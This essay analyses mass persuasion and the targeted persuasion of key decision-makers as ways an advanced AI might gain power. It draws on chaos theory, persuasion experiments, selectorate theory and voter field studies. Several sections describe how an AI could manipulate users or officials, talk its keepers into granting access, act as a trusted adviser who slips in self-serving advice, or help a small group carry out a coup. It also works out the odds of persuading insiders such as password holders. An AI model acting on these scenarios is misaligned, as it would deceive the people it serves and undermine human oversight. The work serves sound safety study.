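# Mass persuasion and the persuasion of key decision-makers as routes to power for advanced AI

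## What the question is and how persuasion is measured

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people think or do through communication, without force or payment. Writers on the risks of advanced AI list it, alongside cyberattack, military technology and economic dominance, as a way an AI system, or a small group of people controlling one, might gain political power. Researchers can now test parts of this idea because language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can argue a case in written conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that these models already change people's opinions more in text than professional canvassers and champion debaters do.

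An actor of this kind that wants to dominate a country could try to persuade millions of voters or a single minister. In a two-candidate election with 30 million voters, a message that makes one voter in a hundred switch to the other candidate moves 300,000 votes and changes the margin by two percentage points, which is enough to change the result only if the race is close. The minister may be able to sign an order or withdraw an objection the same afternoon, but the argument has to work on that particular person.

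An advanced AI could gain power through persuasion by changing the average opinion or behaviour of a large population (the *aggregate route*) or the decisions of a few identified people who hold authority or access (the *targeted route*). A *key decision-maker* is someone whose single choice can change what a state, army, company or other institution does, such as a defence minister or the head of a firm that runs large data centres.

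The greatest power that either route could lead to is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) to mean a lead in technology or other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes this definition and makes it stricter by requiring the holder to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. The default expectation in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, is that a national AI project would gain this advantage by automating AI development and then other technologies. The agenda also lists as an open question whether such a project could do so through propaganda, manipulation and persuasion instead.

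Bostrom's standard for a decisive advantage is very high, and it is hard to see how persuading either the public or key decision-makers could meet it directly. A party that wins an election by persuasion still faces courts, an opposition and every other country. Persuasion is more likely to matter as an intermediate step, because it could give an actor a budget, a chain of command or freedom from oversight. Whether the actor then gained a decisive advantage would depend on what it did with them.

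### Predicting a crowd and predicting a person

Anyone who plans to gain power by persuasion needs to predict, at least roughly, what effect their messages will have. How well anyone can do this depends partly on how human minds and societies work.

Some processes have shortcuts that give their outcome without tracing every step. An astronomer can find the position of an idealised planet a thousand years from now by putting the date into a formula. In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram contrasted such cases with simple computer programs whose outcome, as far as anyone can tell, can be found only by tracing every step. A process without a shortcut is *computationally irreducible*, which means that no method of finding its state after a million steps is faster than working through all of them.

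An irreducible process can still have predictable averages. The essay *Coarse-graining of complex systems* (2016) describes *coarse-graining* as replacing the details of a system's parts with local averages while keeping the ability to calculate what the whole will do. A gas is the standard example. An engineer can calculate the pressure in a sealed tank from the temperature, the volume and the amount of gas without knowing where any molecule is, but no one can work out which molecule will hit a particular patch of glass at noon (an example from *The Structure of Opacity*).

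The molecule's path becomes unpredictable because collisions magnify small errors. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's disks. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk. This sensitivity to small errors, called chaos, prevents prediction when the starting state is known only approximately. It differs from irreducibility, which rules out a shortcut even when the starting state is known exactly.

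How often does throwing away detail actually help? Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried it on the 256 simplest cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are on or off, with a rule that sets a cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a new rule that would govern the blocks. The condition for success was

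$$\text{blur}\big(F^{\,nT}(x)\big) = G^{\,n}\big(\text{blur}(x)\big) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } n$$

where $x$ is the starting row, $F$ one step of the original rule, $G$ one step of the new rule, "blur" the grouping into blocks, $T$ the number of fine steps in one coarse step and $n$ the number of coarse steps. In words, running the detailed system and then blurring the result must give the same answer as blurring first and running the new rule. They managed this for 240 of the 256. Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random, but if a block of three cells counts as "on" only when all three are on, the blocks follow a rule whose long-run behaviour is trivial to foresee.

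The 240 successes are weaker than they sound, because the coarse rule is sometimes as complicated as the original. Rule 110, the one automaton in the set that has been proven irreducible, became fully predictable only in the trivial respect that a certain five-cell pattern never appears after the first row. A perfectly reliable forecast can therefore leave out what the forecaster wanted to know.

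Applied to people, these ideas suggest a dilemma for anyone seeking power by persuasion, because individuals may be easier to sway than populations but harder to predict. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that manipulation is easier when the manipulator can foresee how a person will respond, so any inherent unpredictability in human behaviour offers some protection even against an arbitrarily intelligent machine. One imaginable method is to build a working copy of someone's brain, try thousands of messages on the copy and send the real person the best one. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that this could work, because where the brain is chaotic, even the best physically possible copy would diverge from the original in about a second.

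Both halves of the dilemma can be challenged. Heninger and Johnson note that in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably, and AI Impacts considers chaos at least possible on almost every scale relevant to human behaviour, so a population may be harder to predict than a tank of gas. AI Impacts also concedes that plenty of individual behaviour is clearly predictable. Control does not always require prediction, either. The essay *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, a chaotic device that rapid vibration can force to stand upright. A persuader in conversation is in a somewhat similar position, because they can adjust their approach after each reply. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how far people can be predicted and how far they can be persuaded.

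### How to read a persuasion experiment

The trials by Hackenburg and colleagues use the standard design. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned each of them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a conversation with a human persuader, or a chat with ChatGPT about something non-political. Afterwards they rated the proposal again.

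Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, measured or not. The people who had the non-political chat are the *control group*. They are necessary because answers shift between a first and a second questioning for reasons unrelated to any argument, and the control group shows by how much. The *persuasive effect* is what remains after subtraction:

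$$\text{effect} = \text{average among those who got the message} - \text{average in the control group}$$

A study also has to measure the participants' own opinions. Some evaluations instead ask raters how persuasive a message seems. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) report in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that OpenAI did this for its o1 model, and they object that such ratings rarely track how much a message changes minds.

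Every estimate has a margin of error, usually given as a *95% confidence interval*. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The human persuaders' remaining effect was 0.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 1.9. This interval includes zero, but it also includes an effect as large as the AI's estimated effect, so the result doesn't show that the human persuaders had no lasting effect.

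The same follow-up shows *decay*, the loss of an effect over time. Among the people who came back, the AI's effect had been 12.9 points straight after the conversation, and about a seventh of that remained at the follow-up. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, meaning that they had not published their plan for it beforehand, so they had more room to make choices after seeing the data. A campaign needs its effect to last until polling day, but a minister has to stay convinced only until they sign, provided that the decision is hard to reverse.

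The units used to measure persuasion cause more confusion than anything else in this literature. In the invented example below, 100 voters rate a policy from 0 (fully against) to 100 (fully for), with 50 dividing the two sides. In each row, a message raises the average rating by exactly 10 points.

| Invented electorate | Before | After | Voters who changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps | 50 at 20, 50 at 80 | 50 at 30, 50 at 90 | 0 |
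| A few total converts | 10 at 0, 90 at 60 | 10 at 100, 90 at 60 | 10 |
| Everyone near the line | 100 at 45 | 100 at 55 | 100 |

A 10-point shift can thus mean that nobody changed sides or that everyone did. The phrase "percentage points" is ambiguous because researchers use it for both quantities. Hackenburg and colleagues use it for points on the agreement scale, and found an AI effect of about 14 points in their first two studies. They also report that 48% of the people who began opposed to a proposal supported it after talking to the AI. This is a raw share with no control group subtracted, so some of those people might have changed their answer without talking to the AI.

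Chen and colleagues report both kinds of measure for an experiment in which a chatbot argued for policies favourable to undocumented immigrants. On an index that averaged three questions, each with a five-step scale, the chatbot's effect was 0.363 steps immediately and 0.206 five weeks later, so more than half of the effect lasted. The share of people who supported one of the three policies, lower college fees, rose by about 13 percentage points at first but was up by only about 5 at the follow-up, so less than half of that gain lasted. The comparison is loose because the index covers all three questions and the share covers only one. Still, we would expect the share to lose more of its gain if some people had only just crossed into support, because a small drop in their scores would mean they no longer counted as supporters.

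All of these figures are averages over large groups, so they leave out differences between individuals. The average is what matters for the aggregate route, but for the targeted route it is little more than a first guess at how one person will respond. An experimenter sees each participant either with the message or without it, never both, and so cannot tell which participants the message changed. Nor can an experimenter measure the effect on a single minister by comparison with a control group.

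### Receiving and accepting a message

Most of the evidence on language models comes from *survey experiments*, in which recruited and usually paid participants see a message and answer questions about it. A *field experiment* randomises persuasion in the setting where it normally happens. For example, canvassers knock on some doors and not on others, and researchers later measure opinions or votes in both groups. The two methods can produce very different results. Participants in a survey experiment have agreed to pay attention, unlike voters at home. In field experiments during American general elections, the average effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate is close to zero.

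Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals what share of a video's effect in their survey experiment would survive if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Applying that range to the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks gives an effect of 0.05 to 3 percentage points. These are guesses by a small panel, and their sixtyfold spread shows how little anyone can infer from a survey experiment about effects outside it.

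The political scientist John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), supplied the distinction that explains much of the gap. Persuasion takes two steps: a person must first *receive* a message, and only then can that person *accept* it. As a rough formula,

$$\text{share persuaded} = \text{share who receive} \times \text{share of receivers who accept}$$

Suppose an argument convinces 5 of every 100 people who hear it, but only one voter in 50 hears it. It then convinces one voter in 1,000. A survey experiment ensures by design that people are exposed to the argument, so it measures only how often the argument convinces those who hear it. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their discussion. They note that across digital content, exposure varies far more than persuasiveness per exposure, so in mass persuasion the number of people a message reaches can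 matter more than how good the message is.

The first step works differently when the audience is one person. A campaign that reaches only 2% of voters still has an audience, but a message to a minister has none if the private office stops it. Hackenburg and colleagues expect identity checks on communication channels to tighten as AI improves, and point out that a highly persuasive system may still fail to reach the people it is supposed to persuade. An actor on the targeted route therefore has to gain access first, which an AI system already advising the minister from inside the office would have from the start.

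## Theory: how many people each route needs and how predictable they are

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "superpowers", skills in which an AI might surpass people by enough to gain power. One is social manipulation, which an AI could use to recruit human supporters, talk its keepers into giving it access to the outside world, or persuade governments and companies to adopt a policy. To get that access, it might have to persuade only one keeper, while changing a national policy may require persuading three officials or fifteen million voters.

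### Whose support power depends on

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow built a theory of government around the number of supporters a leader needs in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Their *selectorate* is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The winning coalition might be a dozen officers under a military junta, and it is about half the voters in a direct presidential election. Where voters elect a parliament by district and the parliament picks the prime minister, it can be just over a quarter of the voters, because bare majorities in a bare majority of equal-sized districts are enough.

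A small winning coalition looks like an easy target because there are so few people to persuade. But selectorate theory also predicts that these people will be hard to turn against their leader. A leader who needs only a few supporters can reward each of them well, with jobs, contracts or licences. A supporter who helps a challenger into office may lose all of that, because the new leader also needs only a few people and can choose them from the whole selectorate. In the simplest version of the model,

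$$\text{defector's chance of a place in the new coalition} = \frac{W}{S}$$

where $W$ is the size of the winning coalition and $S$ the size of the selectorate. With 50 places and 100,000 eligible people, the chance is 1 in 2,000. In a democracy where the coalition is half the voters, it is 1 in 2, and the rewards at stake are smaller anyway. An argument for defecting from a dictator has to outweigh a large and nearly certain loss.

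This obstacle protects leaders against replacement, but it does much less to stop someone who only wants to change one of the leader's decisions, since that may only require convincing the leader. Selectorate theory also assumes that supporters weigh up rewards, so it helps with counting the people who matter but is almost no help in predicting how readily they change their minds.

In an election, each side already has most of its coalition, and the persuader has to supply only the difference. Suppose candidate A has a share $a$ of the vote and candidate B a share $b$, and a share $s$ of all voters moves from B to A. The new margin is

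$$(a + s) - (b - s) = (a - b) + 2s$$

Each voter who switches from B to A changes the margin by two votes, because B loses one and A gains one. Persuading one of B's supporters to stay at home, or a non-voter to vote for A, changes it by only one. If A trails by 49% to 51%, slightly more than one voter in a hundred must switch, which is about one in 51 of B's supporters. If the message reaches only a tenth of those supporters, about one in five of the people it reaches must switch. $s$ is a net figure, so voters whom B's campaign wins over are subtracted from it.

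AI might also shrink the winning coalition. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group could use AI to seize a country. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. If AI systems did this work, human refusals would matter much less. The paper considers the risk comparable in importance to a takeover by AI itself, and suggests that similar dynamics could let someone take over the world.

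An actor who already controls the AI systems may have hardly anyone left to persuade, while one who doesn't has a strong reason to concentrate on persuading the few people who control them.

### Persuading a whole society

*Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes, is the most detailed early treatment of the aggregate route. Barnes starts by arguing that friends and partners probably influence people's opinions much more than advertisements do, but no campaign has the staff time to give every voter a charismatic friend. An AI could spend hours a day with each of millions of people, so it could have a large effect on opinion even if it were no better at persuading than a human.

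She describes two "moderately competent" systems that might do this. The first is a companion bot. Half of its users would form an emotional bond with it after some months, and it would influence their opinions much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, except that somebody else would choose the opinions. The second is an assistant bot, which would earn trust by being right about everyday matters its users can check. Half of them would then rely on it for questions they can't check and let it select and summarise their news.

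Barnes sets a much higher bar for "highly competent" persuasion. The AI must have about an even chance of getting a person to trust it above all other sources for the next few days. The person talks to it for as long as they like, after being warned that it may lie, fake its evidence and try to manipulate them. Trust for a few days gets around the problem of decay if the person comes back for another conversation before it wears off.

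Barnes expects machine learning to be good at persuasion mainly because persuasion gives fast feedback. A developer can pay people to chat with a system and then ask them what they think. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys five million hours, or 30 million ten-minute conversations. Planning a business over several years yields far fewer examples. She therefore thought that persuasive AI might arrive well before AI capable of long-term strategy. The order is important to her argument because a machine that could out-plan governments would have many ways to gain power besides persuasion.

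She gave a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would become technically possible at least a year before long-term strategic planning, given about $100 million of dedicated effort, and a 30% chance each for the companion and the assistant. She calls these numbers "very made-up". She also judged persuasion, considered apart from other failures to control AI, to be perhaps a tenth as dangerous as those failures.

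Barnes's worst case also doesn't require anyone to win an election. Ideologies compete for followers, and they tend to grow when followers are under pressure to convert others. At present they lose followers all the time, because children drift away from their parents' beliefs and converts misunderstand what they hear. Persuasive AI could prevent these losses. Barnes thinks the result could be stable authoritarian rule, or a society split into groups that hear only their own side and can't cooperate. The second outcome would be harmful but wouldn't give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, so it is stronger evidence that persuasion is dangerous than that it is a route to power.

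Barnes also collected reasons for doubt. For most of human history, people benefited from being able to manipulate others and to resist manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy tricks for a stranger to exploit. MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research programme on mind control, had little success, although Barnes suspects that its researchers weren't especially careful. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. People also don't always act on the opinions they profess, and a system that learns from professed opinions may become good at changing only those.

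In 2021 she could see no scalable way to change political opinions in a very short interaction. When Hackenburg and colleagues later compared AI with expert human persuaders, single conversations produced large shifts, but most of the effect had gone by the follow-up. This makes her point about repeated contact more important than it was when she wrote it.

The evolutionary argument also has a gap, because it concerns brief contact with people the listener has no reason to trust. The forum essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues against picturing the AI as a salesman, because people will have excellent reasons to believe a capable AI adviser whose advice is usually good. The danger is that they may not notice the occasional piece of advice that serves the adviser's ends, or may not care enough to investigate. Human defences against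 strangers may not help much there. However, such an adviser has to be useful nearly all the time, and each bad recommendation risks the trust that the next one depends on.

### Winning over a few people

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, discusses possible historical precedents for the targeted route. It describes how small groups of Europeans defeated much larger powers in the early sixteenth century. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men and faced an empire of several million people. By the final assault on its capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory with 168 soldiers, got near the emperor by promising peace, took him hostage and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander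 who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, captured ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade.

Kokotajlo thinks that the conquistadors' technology was better than their opponents' but not overwhelmingly so, and that experience had made them better at strategy and diplomacy. They knew when they could break a promise and how to exploit local rivalries. If he is right, an AI would need about as large an advantage over its opponents as Cortés had over his, not the ability to convince any person of any claim. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers end up as the real rulers of the winning side.

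Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that disease helped the conquerors. Smallpox killed soldiers and commanders in Mexico, and in Peru it killed the Inca emperor and set off the civil war that was under way when Pizarro arrived. One reply pointed out that Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the concession after reading three long histories of the period. His best answer is the Portuguese campaign, because neither plague nor civil war played a part in it and the enemy sometimes had more cannon. But Afonso wanted ports and didn't overthrow the empires behind them.

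The conquests are weaker evidence about persuasion than about small forces. Cortés and Pizarro each talked their way into meeting an emperor and then used violence. Cortés did persuade whole peoples to fight for him, but many of them already resented Aztec rule. He offered them a credible chance of winning, which an AI without soldiers or money might find hard to do.

Today's equivalent of the emperor may be the head of an AI company. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* calls such people the first and most obvious targets, and claims that persuasion a little above human level would be enough. It reasons that the people who end up running AI companies tend to be those who expect AI to turn out well, and that, like everyone else, they are partial to things they helped to make. This is a guess about a handful of people, and one could also guess that they would be harder to persuade, since they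 have heard more warnings about manipulative AI than almost anyone and employ staff whose job is to catch it.

A targeted attempt rarely depends on one person alone, and the institution's rules for combining people's decisions can matter as much as anyone's susceptibility. Take a committee of nine that decides by majority. If each member independently has a probability $p$ of agreeing, the probability of getting at least five votes is

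$$P = \sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{9-k}$$

where $\binom{9}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ members out of nine. With $p = 0.3$ this gives about 10%, and with $p = 0.6$ about 73%. A majority vote exaggerates whatever tendency the members have: it makes an unlikely agreement less likely and a likely one more so.

Some decisions need approval from everyone in a chain of people. If there are five people and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance of success is $0.8^5$, or 33%. In other cases, persuading any one of several people is enough, such as when ten employees each have the password to the same system. If each independently has a 10% chance of yielding, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

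| What the actor needs | Chance for each person | If people decide independently | If everyone always decides alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least five of nine | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| At least five of nine | 60% | 73% | 60% |
| All five in a chain | 80% | 33% | 80% |
| At least one of ten | 10% | 65% | 10% |

Each of the ten employees is unlikely to yield, and the actor may have no idea which one will, but it doesn't need to know. The unpredictability that Heninger and Johnson describe therefore protects an individual better than it protects an institution in which persuading any one of several people is enough.

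But each refusal risks exposing the actor. Suppose the actor approaches the ten one after another, and each person who refuses has a 20% chance of raising an alarm that ends the whole attempt. The chance of success then falls from 65% to 34%. An institution can therefore protect itself by encouraging people to report approaches as well as by requiring more signatures.

The last column of the table is an extreme case, but committee members do listen to one another and often rely on the same staff. Such agreement helps an actor who needs to persuade every member, but hurts an actor who needs to persuade only one. If all five people in the chain took advice from the same AI system, they might provide little more protection than one person would.

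Existing support matters in a committee, as it does in an election. If four of the nine members already agree, the actor needs only one of the other five. If each of those five has a 30% chance of being persuaded, the actor's chance of success is 83%, compared with 10% when all nine are undecided. Much of an actor's apparent persuasive success may therefore come from choosing decisions that were already close.

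### Why a large population can still surprise

Now take a million people, each with an independent 1% chance of changing their vote because of a campaign. The expected number of changes is 10,000. The standard deviation, which measures how far the result typically strays from its expected value, is

$$\sqrt{Np(1-p)} = \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 100$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $p$ the chance for each. About 95 times in 100, the total will fall between 9,800 and 10,200. No one could say which voters will change, yet the forecast for the crowd is good to within 2%. This is the advantage that the aggregate route seems to have over the targeted one.

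It depends on knowing the 1%. Suppose the true rate is uncertain by half a percentage point and is the same for everyone, so that a scandal or a badly chosen slogan raises or lowers it for the whole population at once. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, then has two parts:

$$\text{variance} = Np(1-p) + N(N-1)\sigma^2$$

Here $p$ is the average rate and $\sigma$, the uncertainty about it, is 0.005. The first part of the variance is still about 10,000, but the second is about 25 million, so the standard deviation rises from 100 to about 5,000. A campaign that needs 9,000 changes to win was practically certain to succeed under independence, but now its chance is roughly 58%.

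Large numbers make a crowd predictable only to the extent that its members decide independently. With 100 million voters in the example, the independent part of the error shrinks to a tenth of one per cent of the expected total, but the shared part stays at half of it. Very little dependence is enough to cause this, since the correlation between any two voters' decisions is only about 0.0025, far too small to notice in any pair.

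People's decisions are linked in many ways besides shared news. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) gives the example of road traffic, where each driver responds to the cars nearby and the flow of the whole road can become chaotic. Political opinions may spread similarly through friends and workplaces, but it is an open question whether they do so chaotically.

A campaign can reduce the shared uncertainty by testing its message first. A trial on 10,000 people would measure a 1% rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point, so the typical error for a million voters would fall from 5,000 to about 1,000. This works if the voters on polling day resemble the people in the trial. The trial can't account for a later scandal or a rival who copies the method.

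An AI assistant with millions of users would link those users in a new way, because whoever controlled it could push them all in the same direction on the same day. That would help an actor attempting mass persuasion, but a mistake would also reach everyone at once. If a single manipulation were exposed, the assistant could lose the trust of its whole audience at the same time, whereas a large group of human canvassers would lose it household by household.

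### What chaos rules out

Individuals raise a different problem, because there is no crowd over which to average. The case that Heninger and Johnson make from chaos theory rests on how quickly errors grow. In a chaotic system, a small error in the first measurement keeps doubling, so a forecast stays useful only for a time

$$T = \tau \log_2\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the initial error, $\Delta$ the largest error the forecaster can accept and $\tau$ the time an error takes to double. Halving the initial error extends the forecast by only one more $\tau$. The evidence for chaos in the whole human brain is clearest during epileptic seizures, for which AI Impacts gives a doubling time of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Measuring such a brain a thousand times more precisely would therefore buy another three to five seconds of forecast.

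It is harder to tell whether healthy brains behave chaotically. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary recordings of brain activity show chaos or some kind of noise, and the same tissue can be orderly or chaotic depending on how it is stimulated. When experimenters flashed a light at a retina fewer than nine times a second, the retina responded identically to every flash. At slightly faster rates, its response repeated only every second flash, then every fourth. Above 15 flashes a second, the response became chaotic, and people reported a flicker.

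A persuader needs to predict only whether a minister will sign a document, and many different patterns of neural activity lead to the same signature. So a simulation that loses track of individual neurons within a second has failed as a copy of the brain, but that failure may not protect the minister much. People already predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. AI Impacts suggests that rules of thumb like this may be the best method available to any intelligence, just as historical averages are more accurate than detailed weather simulations for forecasts more than about ten days ahead. If so, a superintelligence might judge character extremely well and still be wrong about people fairly often.

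Whether someone can steer a person they can't predict depends partly on where the disturbances that affect behaviour come from. Controlling a chaotic system generally requires corrections that arrive faster than the errors grow and that act on the same things as the disturbances do. If the brain magnifies atomic-scale disturbances until they affect behaviour, the corrections would have to act on atoms inside the skull, which conversation can't do. If those small disturbances average out first, the ones that matter come from the person's surroundings, and an outsider may be able to influence those. AI Impacts leaves open which of these is true for most behaviour but concludes that complete control of a brain is impossible. That conclusion doesn't rule out persuading someone to approve a budget, which requires far less control.

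The limits of prediction may also make intelligence less useful. AI Impacts discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence helps more with short-term tasks than with long-term ones, where everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. They cite evidence from Sweden that doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities on average than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If political success depends so little on intelligence, people with narrow AI tools might be able to compete with a superintelligent politician. AI Impacts is only partly convinced, because politicians may also need charisma, and selecting people for both traits could produce the same Swedish figures even if intelligence remained useful. It expects a superintelligence to have a smaller advantage than people often imagine, but not one close to zero.

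In a reply to Heninger and Johnson on the forum LessWrong, a reader imagines an AI that can do the work of ten trillion unusually able people, each working at a hundred times human speed. Such a system would be far more capable than humanity, though not omniscient. Chaos theory limits how well it could forecast one person's reply to one sentence, but not how many approaches it could prepare or how quickly it could change course after a refusal.

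AI Impacts proposes finding the most effective brainwashing people have achieved and using it as a rough guide to the upper limit of persuasion, though its investigators hadn't done this when they wrote. Barnes's remark about MKUltra is a small piece of such evidence and suggests that the limit is low for coercive methods. It is much weaker evidence about an adviser whom people choose to consult every day.

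### Manipulation in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers have disagreed about whether to formally track persuasion as a danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities the company tests for before it releases a model, and what safeguards each level of capability requires. The first version, from December 2023, covered persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons and models' ability to act autonomously. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025, saying it would instead investigate misuse and rely on its rules for users, which include a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying.

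Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction five months later, in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. It depends on the expected harm and sets no minimum number of people, so in principle it could apply to a model used to mislead either a few officials or an electorate.

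OpenAI's reasons concern the kind of harm its framework is meant to address. The 2025 version tracks a capability only if it threatens severe harm that is measurable and either sudden or irreversible. A slow drift in public opinion fits those criteria poorly, but a minister's decision can fit them much better if the minister signs an order that nobody can reverse.

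## Field experiments on voters

Election campaigns are the nearest existing equivalent of mass persuasion by AI, because they try to change the choices of millions of people at once. Since the late 1990s, American political scientists have worked with campaigns that agree not to contact a randomly chosen part of their audience. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) analysed 49 studies of real campaigns and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election is zero.

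### Forty-nine studies of campaign contact

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman collected forty of these studies from existing research, partly by asking other researchers for unpublished work. The campaigns used letters, phone calls, doorstep visits, leaflets, television and online advertising. Kalla and Broockman converted each result into the percentage-point change in support for the campaign's candidate among contacted voters.

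Contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). That is about one voter persuaded in every 800, or one in 175 at the upper end of the interval. Only two studies found an effect clearly different from zero, and in one of them the candidate knocked on doors in person. Kalla and Broockman also heard of at least five trials with null results that nobody had written up, so the published average is more likely to be too high than too low. Voters misreporting their choices in surveys can't explain the result, because trials that randomised whole precincts, and so didn't depend on surveys, found an average effect of −0.02 points.

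The evidence was weakest for personal conversation, which one might expect to persuade best. Eight earlier trials found an average effect of −2 points, with a margin of error of more than 3 points. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine new studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, the community affiliate of the AFL-CIO, a large American labour federation. Seven were randomised. The other two surveyed voters repeatedly and compared how opinions changed among those canvassers had reached and those they had not. This method is weaker because the people canvassers reach may have been changing their minds for other reasons.

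In the randomised studies, Working America first invited voters by post to take an online survey. The survey asked dozens of political, social and cultural questions so that voters wouldn't connect it with a later visit. Canvassers then visited the people who had answered. Every visit began the same way until the canvasser had identified the voter, and the conversation then turned either to the candidates or to an unrelated placebo topic. Many people never open the door, and the placebo visits let the researchers compare only those who did. In the persuasive version, canvassers asked which issue mattered most to the voter and then described the candidates' records on it.

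Follow-up surveys asked people whom they would vote for, how favourably they saw each candidate and sometimes who was best qualified. Kalla and Broockman combined the answers into one index and counted a shift of one standard deviation in it as 50 percentage points, because a yes-or-no vote has a standard deviation of 0.5 when the electorate is evenly split. The effects they report in percentage points therefore partly reflect how much people liked a candidate.

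Four of the randomised experiments measured opinion within two months of the 2016 election. Their average effect was about −0.25 points, with an interval of roughly 2 points either way. When the researchers combined Working America's late studies with the older trials of personal contact, the average was 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

Poor canvassing can't explain these results, because Working America's staff did well elsewhere. They raised support for their candidate by about 11 percentage points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, and they raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly 2 points in the 2016 general election.

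Kalla and Broockman think the reason is that, by the last weeks of a general election, voters have already heard from the news most of the facts and arguments a canvasser could offer, and have kept the ones they care about. Most people also choose by the party label on the ballot, since fewer Americans than before hold views that pull them towards both parties. If this is right, campaigns should have more success months before the election, and in contests where voters can't choose by party.

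### Early contact and careful targeting

Four studies measured the effect of early contact immediately afterward and again closer to the election or after it. Three also include an estimate for the same kind of contact late in the campaign. The figures are percentage-point changes in support.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
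| Letters, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, Texas governor's race | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington State special election | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

All four early effects were statistically significant when first measured, but none of the later estimates was. The television effect had disappeared within a week. Repeating the message may not overcome this decay, since campaigns that repeated theirs near election day had no clear success. But the late estimates are imprecise, and Ohio is the only place where the gap between the effects of early and late contact is too large to dismiss as chance.

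Early contact doesn't always work, either. Across all the trials of early contact in the older literature, the immediate effect averaged 2.1 points, with an interval that just includes zero. Without one study, which tested seven kinds of advertising and found no clear effect from any of them, the average is 3.2 points and the interval runs from 1.3 to 5.0.

The other, rarer circumstance in which campaigns changed votes was when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and a campaign spent heavily on finding the voters who would object to them. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its views. Many of them didn't realise that the Republican senator often disagreed with them. Letters correcting the mistake changed the vote by 3.9 points. But most voters don't answer surveys, so a campaign could find only a fraction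 of its potential converts this way.

Working America used experiments to decide which voters to target. In North Carolina in 2016, its canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law that restricted which toilets transgender people could use. An early trial suggested that the flyers won over Black voters but put off white ones. The organisation hadn't foreseen this, and it removed many white voters from its list.

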